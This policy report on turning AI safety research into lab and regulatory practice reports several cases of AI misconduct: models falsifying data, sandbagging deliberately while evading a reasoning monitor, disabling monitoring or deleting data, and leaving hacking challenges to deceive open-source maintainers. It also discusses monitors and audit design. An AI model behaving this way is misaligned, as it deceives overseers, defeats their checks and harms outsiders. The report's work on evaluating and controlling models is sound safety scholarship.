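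Apollo's relationship with OpenAI lasted, but OpenAI gave it only three days with Astra, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because in about half of the runs at the highest level of effort, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo couldn't check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had been as aware of testing, since it had never had access to that model's reasoning.

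A funder can document that OpenAI now regularly lets Apollo test its models, but can only guess whether the 2025 training results changed Astra. OpenAI reports that it taught Astra its rules through a large set of worked examples, which sounds related, but it does not mention the joint study when describing this.

METR, a US non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without help, has stayed more independent of the labs. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects large gifts from several donors. It accepts free access to models but says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations. In 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe, for example by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and OpenAI described the assessment in GPT-5's system card.

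As a condition of access to sensitive information, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its own account of the work. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR could accept the arrangement because it could explain it openly. A programme that needs to publish everything it learns should agree publication terms before its researchers see anything confidential, because the lab will have the bargaining power by the time of publication.

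METR is not among the outside testers in the Astra card, but the card uses the "time horizon", an idea METR popularised. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK institute applied this measure to competition mathematics that models had to solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters a good deal for safety because a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. METR's idea reached OpenAI's card through a government body, so a funder who searched the card for METR's name would have missed it.

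The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit with Open Philanthropy among its main early funders, published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024 with the company Scale AI and a group of academics. WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help somebody build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Its makers wanted to measure how much of this knowledge a model has and to test ways of removing it.

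OpenAI now uses WMDP for a different purpose, testing whether one model can detect another's deliberate underperformance. It told Astra to do badly on purpose, as a model might to appear less dangerous than it is, and accuracy on 400 questions fell from 85% to 69%. A second model read Astra's reasoning for signs of cheating. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the second model caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. It had caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. WMDP suited the test because it is a large, familiar set of questions on a subject where hidden ability would matter. This use is unlikely to have been planned, but it was possible because the questions had been published for anyone to adapt.

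The organisations in all three cases, Apollo, METR and the Center for AI Safety, had long-term funding and still had staff who could answer questions when a new model arrived. A team that disperses at the end of a three-year programme might produce an equally good test, but it would not be available for three days in late summer when a lab suddenly had a model to check.

### The Superalignment grants

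In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In December the company announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers, partly funded by Eric Schmidt. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship.

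On paper, this arrangement was nearly ideal. The lab that would use the results chose the projects, helped pay for them, and had a team of specialists to read the findings. By the standards of the Navy's staged agreements, the lab had committed itself before the research began.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its remaining members around the company. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and he soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work, also left for Anthropic that August. A researcher who won an OpenAI grant that spring would have lost two sets of contacts before finishing the first experiments.

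The grants were still useful, because researchers kept publishing papers that acknowledged the funding, and both OpenAI's remaining staff and Leike, at his new employer, could read them. That may be enough for work that ends in a paper. But when a lab has to rebuild a method inside its own systems, someone there must argue for the engineers and computing power, and the people most likely to do so had left.

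OpenAI's money did not protect the projects from this, because $10 million was trivial for the company and nobody there would have had to explain losing it. Two named contacts in separate teams would have been better protection, ideally with one in a product team, which is less likely to be disbanded in a dispute about research priorities. Because labs reorganise this often, the foundation in the hypothetical monitoring project should expect to need its two-month rule for a change of contact.

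### How quickly results expire

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. It measures capability and is not directly related to safety, but it shows how quickly a very hard test can stop being useful. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best models could solve very few of the problems. About 14 months later, Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that top scores were too high for the test to distinguish between good models.

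Safety tests wear out in the same way, even when a frontier lab uses them regularly. A Stanford team released Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions, in August 2024 with funding from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic adopted it for its system cards. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the scores on the 35 challenges that the company could run. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in February 2026, about 18 months after Cybench's release.

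ExploitBench became too easy more quickly. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its next flagship model, Astra, scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested. Part of that score may come from memorisation. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different flaw in the same software, which it recalled from its training. OpenAI also retired CVE-Bench, an outside test, as too easy, along with a hacking test of its own, and is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

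If a test stays useful for 14 to 18 months, a three-year ARPA-style programme that designs one in its first year and hands it over at the end will deliver a test that went out of date a year or more earlier. Peer review adds several months to the delay. The director should release versions during the programme, perhaps one every six months, and treat the final version as one of a series. The lab then gets something useful early, and the director learns, while the programme still has money, whether anybody runs it.

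A programme can also hand over the means to make new test questions. When ExploitBench became too easy, OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on the new version was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for a cheaper model in the same family, so the test again distinguished between models. The original team's design and scoring remained useful after its questions had become too easy. But OpenAI kept the new version internal, so other labs and outside researchers did not benefit. A foundation could pay a few people to update a public test every quarter. This would cost much less than developing a new one, although funders tend to have little interest in maintenance.

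Old test questions can be reused for new purposes, as WMDP's were. The odd rules about capital letters come from CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks that attach such rules to questions from established tests. How well models could answer the original questions hardly mattered for this purpose.

Findings about how models behave may last longer than tests, because they can describe a problem that many models share, but they also need to be checked on new models. For example, someone who concluded from GPT-5.5 that models cannot control their written reasoning would have been right in the spring of 2026 and largely wrong by September.

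### Work that labs do for themselves

A lab can build its own version of almost anything a programme offers, usually with advantages an outside funder can't buy. OpenAI's attacking system, GPT-Red, automatically searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards. One portion of the automated attacks on Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $300,000, which a foundation could afford. But the attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safety rules, and used both to improve their next attempt.

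The same applies to data. To predict how Astra would behave with OpenAI's own engineers, the company had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. It flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That is only six to 13 in every 10,000 tasks, so a test on a few hundred invented examples would probably have found none, and no outside team has a collection of real work on this scale.

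AI models are starting to do some of this research themselves. OpenAI keeps a set of 41 faults from its experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to find. Astra found 32 of them. Six of the 41 tasks concern alignment. In these, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or flawed training exercises that OpenAI's staff had come across, without a hint about what to look for. The company gives no separate score for those six and judges the overall result to be below its threshold for high risk. Still, a lab whose model can do this work can run many copies at once, and it has its best model some time before outsiders do. If a programme plans three years of routine fault-finding, the lab may have automated that work by the second year.

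In-house work does, however, have a weakness, which the Astra card illustrates. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task by giving it extremely hard ExploitGym problems and planting easier targets nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55% of cases, and Astra never did.

The UK institute tested a similar question by simulating difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included inventing identities and offering harmful code to the volunteers who maintain free software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it went outside the challenge in two of 500 runs.

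The results are compatible, because the situations differ and Astra often suspected that the institute's simulation wasn't real. But a reader who had only OpenAI's test would think that Astra had stopped going out of bounds. People who share an employer tend to share ideas about what could go wrong, and OpenAI's staff had just spent weeks on one accident. The institute's staff had been studying attacks on free software, so they tested for those.

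A foundation's money seems least likely to duplicate a lab's when it funds independent checks of the lab's conclusions. Labs will probably build better attackers and larger simulations than a charity can, but they have less reason to pay someone to doubt their conclusions, and they can't be independent of themselves. An outside team can also run the same test on several companies' models and publish the comparison. In one case, an outside partner saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model use a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity but reported it.

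### Can a funder rely on voluntary adoption?

Some people who work on AI safety think the adoption gap hardly exists at frontier labs. These companies have more money than any foundation and employ many of the best researchers in the field. They also have a strong motive to use safety research, since an accident like the Hugging Face attack damages their reputation and invites regulation. On this view, when a lab ignores an outside result, it has usually concluded that the result isn't useful, and the remedy is better research.

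There is decent evidence that frontier labs take up safety tests. OpenAI uses eight outside tests of dangerous capabilities and pays to fix their faults. It can also act faster than most hospitals or ministries. Less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, it had turned an academic test into a new check for the behaviour involved, added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

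Others think labs adopt results selectively and can later drop them. On this view, a new test is easy for a lab to adopt, and a good score is useful in marketing, but labs are less likely to adopt a result that would delay a release or make the product worse. The evidence for this view comes mostly from results that have some drawback for the lab.

The clearest example is Anthropic's promise to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that labs should say in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop, and advised companies on how to write such rules. Anthropic made its promise that September in the first policy of this kind, and OpenAI and Google followed with frameworks of their own. This was a remarkable success for a small non-profit funded by donations, and at that point almost any evaluator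 would have counted it as adoption.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It made the serious argument that one lab's pause may give the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic kept the rest of the policy in a new form, with regular reports on risk. The pledge had lasted about 29 months without Anthropic having to pause under it, and no outside body had the right to object to its removal.

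Access for outside testers can shrink in the same way. GPT-5's card included an assessment by METR, but Astra's did not. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the UK institute could not run the tests it needed to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. It released the model without the institute's verification, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

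Each view is right about some kinds of result. The gap between research and use is small for a test that a lab can run by itself, such as ProtocolQA, but the test soon goes out of date, so a foundation's main job is to keep it current. For training and monitoring methods, nobody outside the labs can measure the gap, because the cards that labs publish with their models don't show where methods come from. Uptake is weakest for rules that would cost a lab money or slow it down. A lab may adopt them sincerely, but it will keep them only as long as its managers think it can bear the expense or delay.

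The optimists' argument about motive is also weaker than it seems. A lab wants to avoid accidents, but it also wants to release its next model before its rivals do, and the two aims conflict most when a test gives a bad result. In 2026, OpenAI adopted strict new controls after an accident, but it also released a model on which the UK institute could not complete its checks. A funder can't tell beforehand which kind of response a future result will get.

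A programme can make it more likely that labs keep using its results. It can ask a lab to state publicly that it will run a test on every major model and publish the score, so that outsiders can at least see if the lab drops the test. It can work with two or three labs from the start, since a lab will find it harder to abandon a practice that its competitors keep. It can also give a copy of the test to a safety institute or an auditor, who can keep running it on public models after the lab stops. None of this helps with a training method, which only the lab can apply. For that, the most useful request is for a named engineer to write a yearly note on whether the lab still uses the method and, if not, why it stopped.

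## Handing AI safety results to safety institutes, auditors and regulators

A public body can help keep an outside safety result in use by running a test itself, paying for further development, or making rules that lead labs to use it. Few bodies do all three, so a programme director has to know which of these a particular body can do before counting on it.

### What the British, American and European bodies can do

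The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests models before release, writes its own software and pays outside researchers, but it makes no rules. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation would change this.

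Its American counterpart began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump has told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the centre was given in 2025, including voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for national security risks. In May 2026 it took on pre-release testing of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*.

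The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only one of its units deals mainly with AI safety. It is the only one of the three bodies that enforces a law against labs. It also buys some research. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including software for testing agents.

The budgets in the table come from *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. It gives the US centre's budget as about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure.

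| Body | Uses tests itself | Pays for further development | Makes labs act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, about $80 million a year | Yes, on models that labs agree to share | Yes, through grants and contracts | No |
| US centre, about $10 million a year | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Has little money for it | No, its standards are voluntary |
| EU AI Office, paid from the Commission's budget | May test models or appoint experts to do so | Buys technical help | Yes, under the EU AI Act |

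### Inspect

In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the tasks, can run any code the model writes in an isolated environment, and records each step so that others can check the result.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, now use Inspect. One of these evaluators, METR, had built its own testing software, Vivaria, but had moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect by January 2026. METR, which is funded by donations, no longer has to maintain a whole testing system by itself.

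Inspect is good evidence that a safety institute can maintain research software for more than two years. It is much weaker evidence that the institute would take over software built by a non-profit, which is what a foundation needs, because in this case a government built the tool and non-profits adopted it.

A programme can still benefit by writing its tests in Inspect's format from the first month, because an institute or evaluator that already runs Inspect can then try them within hours instead of rebuilding them. The institute that built Inspect and its partners also keep a public library, Inspect Evals, which includes versions of Cybench and WMDP, two tests that philanthropy helped to pay for. No one is obliged to run the tests in the library, so a director can check whether an institute has adopted one by looking for the institute's results from that test on new models.

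Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope Inspect will become the standard tool for public bodies, labs and auditing firms. New auditing firms could then enter the market more cheaply. But much of the field would depend on one ministry continuing to pay a team of programmers, though the free licence would let others continue the work if it stopped.

### Contracts and grants from a safety institute

A safety institute can also pay for a team's skills. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a contract notice, records that the UK institute agreed to pay Rethink Priorities UK, a research non-profit, £5 million for research and evaluations. The department had first estimated the value at £2.5 million. It received 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized organisations, and gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%.

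The department invited bids for this contract only through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers, so a research team that had not joined could not compete. Joining is mostly paperwork, and a director can have a team do it in the second year of a programme, well before the grant ends.

The contract shows that a non-profit can win enough public money to keep a small team together for several years. But the institute was paying for a supply of research, so the contract isn't evidence that it would buy a finished test from a team that has disbanded.

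The Alignment Project is a larger source of money for research on making models behave as intended. The AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and that a second round was planned for later in 2026.

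The Alignment Project is a plausible next funder for a team leaving an ARPA-style programme. Its grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing from Amazon, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Labs that help pay for the work will probably hear about good results early. But OpenAI also helped pay for the Superalignment grants, and its own team was no longer in place to receive the results.

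At the launch, the UK government described a combination of "funding, infrastructure, and market incentives". The market incentive was investment in start-ups, which is still push funding because no backer committed to buying or using a method that works.

The AI Security Institute has also made smaller awards. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against "becoming a research funder", because it must not overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. The institute already funds research, but their concern is reasonable. A foundation that wants the institute's help should ask for a few days of a specialist's time and pay for the research from its own funds.

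### GARD, a programme with a customer in the same department

DARPA had an easier task when its programme on attacks against AI systems ended. It launched the programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a driver would still recognise, but that a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences dealt with particular attacks known in advance, while GARD sought defences against broad classes of attack.

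The programme produced tools as well as papers. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for developers, a set of test data, and training materials. Teams at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research developed them. In March 2024, with the programme due to end that fiscal year, the DARPA official Matt Turek said that "some of those tools and capabilities" had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). Turek called the office, which existed to speed up the military's use of AI, a logical partner.

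The handover therefore happened, at least in part, according to the agency that made it. But the agency said so within months of the transfer, when it could hardly have known whether the office would go on to adopt the tools.

The Pentagon created the office in 2022, three years after GARD began, so DARPA could not have named it as the adopter at the start. But DARPA had a department that would keep needing the result, whichever office took charge of it. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to a press release quoted in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

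Some of the tools also continued outside the Pentagon. According to the page for *Armory-library*, the testbed's successor, development of the original would stop in 2024 and users should switch to the new version. IBM had given the developers' toolbox to a Linux Foundation project in 2020. A philanthropic foundation can copy both arrangements without a defence department's backing if it finds someone to pay the programmers.

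### Where law now creates demand

Until recently, no law gave frontier labs a reason to use outside safety tests. New laws have begun to create demand for testing and auditing in general, but a research programme still has to persuade someone to choose the programme's method.

The EU AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market have had to test them for serious risks, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

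In 2025, independent experts drew up a code of practice for the Commission, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter generally requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, but a company can go without them if its model is comparable to one already judged safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. If a foundation trained evaluators, companies would find it harder to use the second exception.

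The phrase "state of the art" helps a research programme, because a lab that keeps using an old test after a clearly better one appears may have to explain why. But the phrase doesn't specify which test is better, so the programme also needs the AI Office's technical staff to know its work. It can show them that work long before the programme ends.

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier labs when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

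Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the requirement for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and whether its internal controls work, so a company that commits to a weak test can comply by running it. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, said that auditors must also identify any material gaps, which gives a good auditor some room to object.

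A research result can therefore enter an Illinois audit in two ways. A lab can choose to name the resulting method in its framework, and the auditor then checks that the lab uses it. The auditor can also choose to use the method to test whether one of the lab's safeguards works.

The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, $3 million is 0.006% of sales, while the maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. Companies may worry more about the published summary of each audit. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported that almost a third of the filing Anthropic made in November 2026 to sell shares to the public dealt with the risks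 its models could pose, and investors who read that much about risk would probably notice a bad audit.

Two California bills have dealt with AI auditing. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems whose developers chose to submit them, and early versions gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection could create demand for certification without making it compulsory, since a company might pay a good deal to reduce its legal risk. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and record-keeping. Neither bill would by itself require a lab to hire an auditor, and Cooley (2026) noted in July that California's existing law on frontier models had no audit requirement.

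Congress could strengthen or weaken all this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, included independent audits under national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have barred states from placing new auditing duties on developers. After the Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor began redrafting it to preserve stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. The new Congress meets in January, and President Trump may not sign what it passes.

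Colorado's experience shows the risk of planning a programme around a law that has not yet taken effect. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and faced lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, it replaced the law with one based mainly on notices. A privacy group said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A research team that had spent two years building tests for the original law would have lost much of the demand for them.

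### The promises of September 2026

Labs made two sets of voluntary promises in September 2026 that overlap with these laws. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could see what a system card leaves out, such as whether a lab uses a training method from an outside paper, or how often its staff ignore a monitor's alarms. No law in force entitles a foundation to that kind of information. But a company can withdraw its promise of access, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and an evaluator who depends on the company for office space and system access has a reason to soften criticism. The arrangement would be much more useful to a research programme if the evaluators could publish which outside methods the lab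 uses.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that under the accord companies are to monitor what their models can do during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the faults.

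On paper, the accord resembles the Illinois audit and covers training more directly, but it has no penalty, and CBS News describes it as a nonbinding pledge. The White House has since set up a task force with 120 days to recommend what the government should do about advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are due in about February 2027 and could add detail to the accord or replace it.

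These promises are mainly useful to a director for getting access early. A researcher who wants to check a method in 2027 will lack the legal backing that auditors will have in 2028, but can reasonably ask a lab that has just promised outside assessments to take part.

### Working backwards from a 2028 audit

An Illinois auditor could use the planted violations from the invented monitoring project, which test whether a lab's monitor catches coding agents going outside their tasks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a lab's framework in Illinois has to cover the risks of using its own models internally, so a lab might well promise to monitor its agents. The auditor would then need a way to test whether the monitor works.

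Suppose the lab wants its first audit report by the end of December 2028. The auditor needs about four months to run the tests and write the report. Before that, auditors need three months of training, including a trial audit, during which the lab also has to arrange access to its monitor. They can't train without a written standard, which takes six months to draft and agree. Nobody should write the standard until the method has given consistent results at two labs, which takes another six months.

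These durations are fairly optimistic assumptions. The table gives the deadline for each step (the end of the month shown) and when a programme starting in January 2027 would finish it.

| Step | Time | Deadline for the 2028 audit | New programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign contracts with research teams | 3 months | May 2026 | March 2027 |
| Build a working method | 12 months | May 2027 | March 2028 |
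| Validate it at two labs | 6 months | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| Write and agree a standard | 6 months | May 2028 | March 2029 |
| Train auditors and arrange access | 3 months | August 2028 | June 2029 |
| Carry out the audit and report | 4 months | December 2028 | October 2029 |

The new programme would miss the 2028 date by ten months. To meet it, the programme would have had to start in March 2026, four months before the governor signed the law. It could only just supply the 2029 audit, because it would finish two months before its three years ended.

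A programme that starts with a working method could still be ready for the first audit. It would sign its contracts by the end of March 2027 and have two months to adapt the method, with no time for delays. Drafting the standard during validation might save three months. That would leave some time for delays with the existing method, but a new method would still miss 2028.

The programme depends most on a lab's goodwill during validation. To measure a catch rate of 80% to within five percentage points, the researchers need about 250 planted violations, which they can write themselves. To measure a false-alarm rate of two per 1,000 sessions to within 0.5 per 1,000, they need about 31,000 ordinary sessions, which an outside team does not have. The lab in the example runs that many in less than two days, and reviewing the 60 or so alarms would take about 15 hours, but getting permission to make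 the measurement could take most of the six months.

The researchers would write the standard with auditors and labs and make it public. A formal international standard often takes about three years, so even a method that was ready today would probably not become one in time for the first audit. The document should explain how to create fresh violations, how many to use, how to count false alarms and what to report, but the violations themselves should stay secret. It also has to rule out conflicts of interest. Researchers who helped a lab build its monitor shouldn't audit that monitor, so the programme needs to train people other than its own staff.

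A lab can also adopt the method after publishing its first framework. According to Skadden, the lab must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. If the standard is ready in March 2029, the lab can add it that April, and the auditor can check it in the autumn.

Missing the first audit is still a disadvantage, because auditors will develop their own checklists in 2028 and may be reluctant to change them. The director should give them a draft that year, even if it isn't ready for a formal audit. A team with a half-tested method can also comment on new international standards without waiting for its final results. The UK institute is due to publish details of these standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced on 1 December 2026.

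### How far to rely on public bodies

Public bodies in this field change quickly, and some people doubt that a foundation should build a programme around them. The US centre's latest head resigned in July 2026 after three months, as reported in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on another outlet's account. The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025.

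Renaming an institute does little harm by itself. The UK institute kept testing models after its name changed, and the US centre took on more pre-release tests after it dropped the word "safety". The departures are more damaging, because a programme depends on particular officials who know its work. A government can also close a body outright, as happened to the organisations that worked with USAID. A director can reduce the risk by publishing the test under a free licence and working with institutes in several countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the UK that have set up similar bodies.

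A small budget limits what an institute can maintain more than what it can use. If a test costs $300,000 a year to keep current, maintaining it would take 3% of the US centre's budget but about 0.4% of the British institute's. Running a finished test costs far less. It therefore makes sense for a foundation to keep paying for maintenance and ask the institutes to run the test and publish the scores, although by a strict definition the institutes would then have only partly adopted it.

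Dependence on labs for access to models is a harder problem. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 and said that only certain US organisations could use that model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

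The European Commission can legally compel a lab to give access to a model if the lab won't do so voluntarily, but only for models on the European market. A model that a lab offers only to American organisations may well fall outside these powers, and such models can be among the most dangerous. Illinois law gives auditors a legal footing, but they work for the developer that hires them. A foundation should therefore plan for periods without access, for example by designing tests that also work on the public version of a model.

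Rules can also make a weak method permanent. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and by May two new models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in its hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A regulation that required those tests in November would have been outdated by May. The methods for making models safe may not last any longer. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that current techniques have "significant limitations".

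Lawmakers can require a result instead of naming a method, as the EU does by referring to the state of the art. The rule then stays current, but companies have more room to choose an easy test and call it the best available. A Utah legislator who opposes a three-year ban on new state rules made a similar point about timing, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

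A written standard can specify what a good test must do, such as use questions the model has not seen and report false alarms, and leave the questions themselves to a version of the test that expires after 12 months. A lab that wanted to keep using an expired version would have to justify it to the auditor. The programme would have to leave money for a new version each year.

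## Paying for the interval and creating demand

A year or more can pass between a programme's last research payment and an adopter's first payment. Somebody has to maintain the result during that interval, and research contracts often don't fund this work. A foundation can fund it directly, pass the result to another funder, or promise money to whoever gets the result into use.

### What the interval costs

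Staff are the most urgent cost because their knowledge, unlike the rest of a result, can't be stored. An engineer whose salary stops will probably have another job within a few months. A grant that arrives after that can pay for a replacement, but the replacement has to learn everything from scratch.

Adopters often want evidence from their own site, so some validation happens after the research officially ends. Software needs maintenance even if nobody changes it, because the programs it relies on change and people find security flaws. Storing data is cheap, but somebody has to decide who may see it, and whoever holds patient records has legal duties for as long as the records exist.

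Patent fees fall due on a fixed schedule. After a first application, an inventor generally has 12 months to file internationally and about 30 months to start applying in individual countries, each of which charges its own fees. A team that first files in month 18 of a three-year programme must therefore start paying those national fees by around month 48, about a year after its money has run out. If nobody pays, the team can no longer get a patent in those countries, and a company that needed exclusive rights may lose interest.

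Suppose the lab's trial in the invented project on monitoring coding agents goes well, but the lab's payments don't start until 12 months after the research money ends. A budget for the year in between might look like this.

| Item | Cost | What happens if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers and a researcher | $750,000 | They leave, and nobody can explain the code |
| Validation on the lab's newest model | $150,000 | The evidence describes a model the lab has replaced |
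| Software upkeep and security fixes | $60,000 | The lab's security staff refuse to run it |
| Secure storage for the planted violations | $20,000 | The set leaks or disappears |
| Patents, licence and legal advice | $70,000 | The lab cannot tell what it may use |

The total is $1.05 million, about 12% of the project's original $9 million. Pay makes up over 70% of the $1.05 million. The proportions would be very different for a medical device, because a clinical trial could cost more than everything else combined.

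### Who holds the result meanwhile

Several parties usually hold parts of a result. The university owns the patents, a researcher controls the code, and the data may sit in a cloud account that the grant pays for. The account is the easiest part to overlook, and the provider may delete the data when the payments stop.

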